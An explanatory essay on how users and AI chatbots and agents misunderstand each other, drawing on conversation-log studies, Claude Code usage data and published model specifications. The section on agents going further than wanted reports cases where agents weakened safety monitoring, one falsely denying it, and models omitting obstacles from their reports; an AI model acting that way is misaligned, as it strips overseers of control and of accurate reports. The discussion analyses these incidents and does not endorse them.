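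*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied two large sets of English conversations. One came from WildChat, in which people agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to several OpenAI models. The other came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that also ran on OpenAI models. After filtering, 55,344 conversations remained from WildChat, one per user, and 13,100 from Bing Chat. The study compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. WildChat came out in 2024 and the paper in March 2025, so the chatbots in these logs are several generations behind current ones.

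GPT-4o-mini labeled the turns in a subset of these conversations. A repair is a turn where the user corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), and a reformulation is one where the user makes the same request in other words. Either partner can clarify by asking what the other meant or by clearing up a possible misunderstanding. An overresponse gives the other partner more than they reasonably asked for.

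| Share of that speaker's turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs | 18% | 3% |
| User reformulates | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than their users to start a clarification (2% of turns against 6%). People who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns, and the human supporters in Shaikh's earlier study asked clarifying questions about as rarely, so 2% isn't unusually low for an assistant. The models differed more from human assistants in how often they asked follow-up questions. Chatbot users asked about 16 times as many as the chatbots did, whereas users with a human assistant asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistant.

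The human assistants and the chatbots clarified equally often, so a shortage of clarifying questions can't by itself explain why the chatbots' users made six times as many repairs. The human assistants may have asked at better moments, or their users may have had simpler requests. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks differ enough to make direct comparisons difficult.

The labels are also imperfect. Three of the researchers checked them by labeling 108 messages from 30 conversations by hand. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 score against the hand labels was 0.75. Its score for clarifications was 0.67, but the sample contained only seven of them. Clarifications are so rare that a few false positives per hundred turns could easily double the measured rate.

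Users can also give up on a conversation and start a new one. WildChat users with several sessions began 10.7% of them by correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour. Shaikh and colleagues count these restarts as a last resort after a misunderstanding. Many probably are, but someone who asks for the same story again may just want another version.

### Why early failures predict later ones

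Misunderstandings tend to cluster within a conversation. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn signaled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation but 30% right after another such turn. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Successful turns also clustered, though less strongly.

This pattern could arise even if no misunderstanding caused another. Suppose a fifth of conversations are hard and go wrong in 40% of turns, while the rest are easy and go wrong in 5%, and no failure affects any later turn. Overall, 12% of turns go wrong, but 28% of turns that follow a failure do, because most failures occur in hard conversations. This is close to what the team found in WildChat. A failed turn could still make later ones worse, for instance by leaving a long and misleading answer in the conversation, but we can't separate the two explanations from the logs alone.

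Shaikh and colleagues also tested how well they could predict from a request alone whether the exchange would go wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict what kind of turn the user would write next without seeing the chatbot's answer. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is low partly because the user's next turn also depends on the chatbot's answer, but it also fits the idea that the wording of a request often leaves out what the listener needs to know.

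They then used this predictor to build a test of 1,740 real requests. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither asked for clarification nor followed up in 96% of the cases that called for a plain answer, but they did one or the other in only about 2% of the cases that called for it. Some of these cases are convincing, such as "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon, a cook or a person editing a picture. But the test also requires a clarifying question after "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people who ask that would be happy with a list of common causes.

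Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when the predictor flagged which requests needed a clarifying question, about twice the score of any model without this help. The gain is partly circular because predictors trained the same way had also selected the test requests.

### Pauses and interruptions in Claude Code

Newer records cover agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used the coding agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

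In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to get test results or other diagnostic information, and 12% to get passwords or other access. These are shares of Claude's stops, so they don't show how often a vague request led to a question. They also don't show whether the questions were useful, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

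Anthropic sampled 500,000 times that users interrupted Claude. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and this is the closest measure of misunderstandings in these data. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Interruptions are a poor measure of how often Claude misunderstands people. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic plausibly attributes this difference to how people supervise Claude. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions, and someone who approves every step can prevent a mistake without interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who found Claude frustrating probably stopped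 using it well before reaching 750 sessions.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have needed less correction, but staff may also have learned to write clearer requests or to judge when they didn't need to intervene.

All these categories come from Claude itself. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic from reading the sessions to check them, though it compared some results with internal data. Claude Code also has a planning mode that may affect how often Claude asks, as the choice of harness did in laboratory tests. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they may notice misunderstandings that a user would miss in a legal summary.

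A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, through April 2026. With fewer than two sessions per person on average, the data give a broad picture of use but make it hard to see how one person's requests change as they build up a history with the agent.

In a separate sample of 998,481 actions that Anthropic recorded from agents other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% seemed irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). That is still about 8,000 actions for which asking a question beforehand could have been much more useful than a correction afterwards.

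### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and each uses its document in training. Training therefore no longer depends only on raters' opinions of what makes a good response to an unclear request.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a model that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI told its models to identify actions that depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. If a model couldn't tell whether the user had changed the subject, it was to assume that the earlier conversation still mattered, if that was plausible.

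The same version describes one way that a user and ChatGPT can lose common ground. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, the software cuts part of it, and the user may not know which part. The user might then write "use the second option", referring to a message that they can still see but that is no longer in the model's input.

OpenAI had also added rules for agents in September 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, like a consultant working under a contract. But the agreement can be implicit, so the agent still has to infer what the user would take for granted.

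The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, and puts faithfulness to human intent first among five core values. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. A new subsection, summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want.

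In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the previous one. On his account, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. It should use what it knows about the user, but not let that override the details of the request. It should also check with users who might regret what they are asking for, such as someone about to send an angry email. But the decision remains theirs, and the model shouldn't act on its prediction of what they would eventually decide.

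Covering the possible meanings of an unclear request works well when the result is something to read, though it makes the response longer. Some of the overresponses in the chat logs may have been attempts to do this. An assistant that doesn't know whether "it" means the ball or the cup could also fetch both. But an agent asked to "clean up my desktop" can't both delete a file and keep it, so it has to ask or do something reversible, such as moving the files to a folder.

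Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override its rule about controlling side effects, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although he reports an assessment from Claude Opus that it made no practical difference.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment than on strict rules, so that Claude can find the best action in situations that rules would not cover. It distinguishes what someone is asking for now from the deeper goals behind the request. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote it, say it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

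These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, which isn't always what the models do. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow it. Both companies also leave the hardest step, noticing the ambiguity, to the model. Their advice to ask when a request is ambiguous helps only if the model recognizes that a phrase like "the file" can be ambiguous.

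### Agents that go further than the user wanted

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that agents have more room to misread what users want because people supervise them less closely. An agent can also do something unwanted for reasons other than misreading the user.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The month before, as ABC News reported, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

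A model that doesn't tell the user about an obstacle, such as a missing file, may have understood the request perfectly. It has failed at a later stage of grounding, because a user who doesn't know the file is missing has no reason to supply it. These results come from tests, so they don't show how often users encounter the problem.

The monitoring cases are harder to interpret. The agents may have misread how much the instructions allowed. Someone who asks a builder to do whatever it takes to finish a kitchen doesn't mean that the builder may disable the smoke alarm, but the words alone don't rule it out. Or the agents may have had enough information to know that nobody wanted what they were doing, and continued because the monitoring was in their way. OpenAI suggested that this kind of harmless over-persistence might be the cause, but said it had no satisfying explanation. A third possibility,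 the most worrying, is that the agents were trying to avoid being monitored.

The false denial counts somewhat against a simple misreading, since an agent that believed it had permission would have no obvious reason to hide what it did. But the agent may also have given a mistaken account of its own actions. Repeating the tasks with an explicit instruction to leave the monitoring alone would help separate the explanations. An agent that had misread its permission should then comply, while a persistent one might not. Compliance would not rule out the other two motives, though, because a clear prohibition might be enough to restrain an agent with either of them.

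The distinction matters because clarifying questions help only when a model has misunderstood the goal. OpenAI's 2025 list of risks separated misunderstood or misaligned goals from mistakes in carrying out a task. Mowshowitz says the new list groups both under failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them separate. The old list wouldn't have settled the monitoring cases either, because it put agents that misunderstand a goal in the same category as agents that pursue the wrong one.

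Companies also choose which incidents to publish and rarely say how many similar tasks went well. Two cases are enough to show that agents sometimes read instructions too broadly, or act as if they had, but not to estimate how often this happens.

### Misunderstandings that leave no trace

In all these records, researchers infer what users wanted mainly from what those users wrote or did afterwards, so a misunderstanding that nobody noticed looks like a success. When a research agent wrote a well-cited answer about the wrong group of patients, the researchers knew it was wrong because they had removed the right group from the question themselves. A real user might have believed the answer and left. Users who notice a mistake may fix it by hand or close the window, as satisfied users also do.

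The number of corrections can rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model misreads 10 requests in 100, and users notice six of these mistakes and correct three. If the model then begins each answer by stating how it interpreted the request, users might notice nine and correct six. The log would contain twice as many corrections, although the model understands requests as well as before and its users are better off.

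People also adapt to what they think a listener knows. Someone who has learned that a chatbot won't remember last week's spreadsheet will describe the blue they want instead of asking for "the same blue as last time". That request appears in the log as a success. The log doesn't show the shorter request the person would have made to a colleague, or how much extra work the description took.
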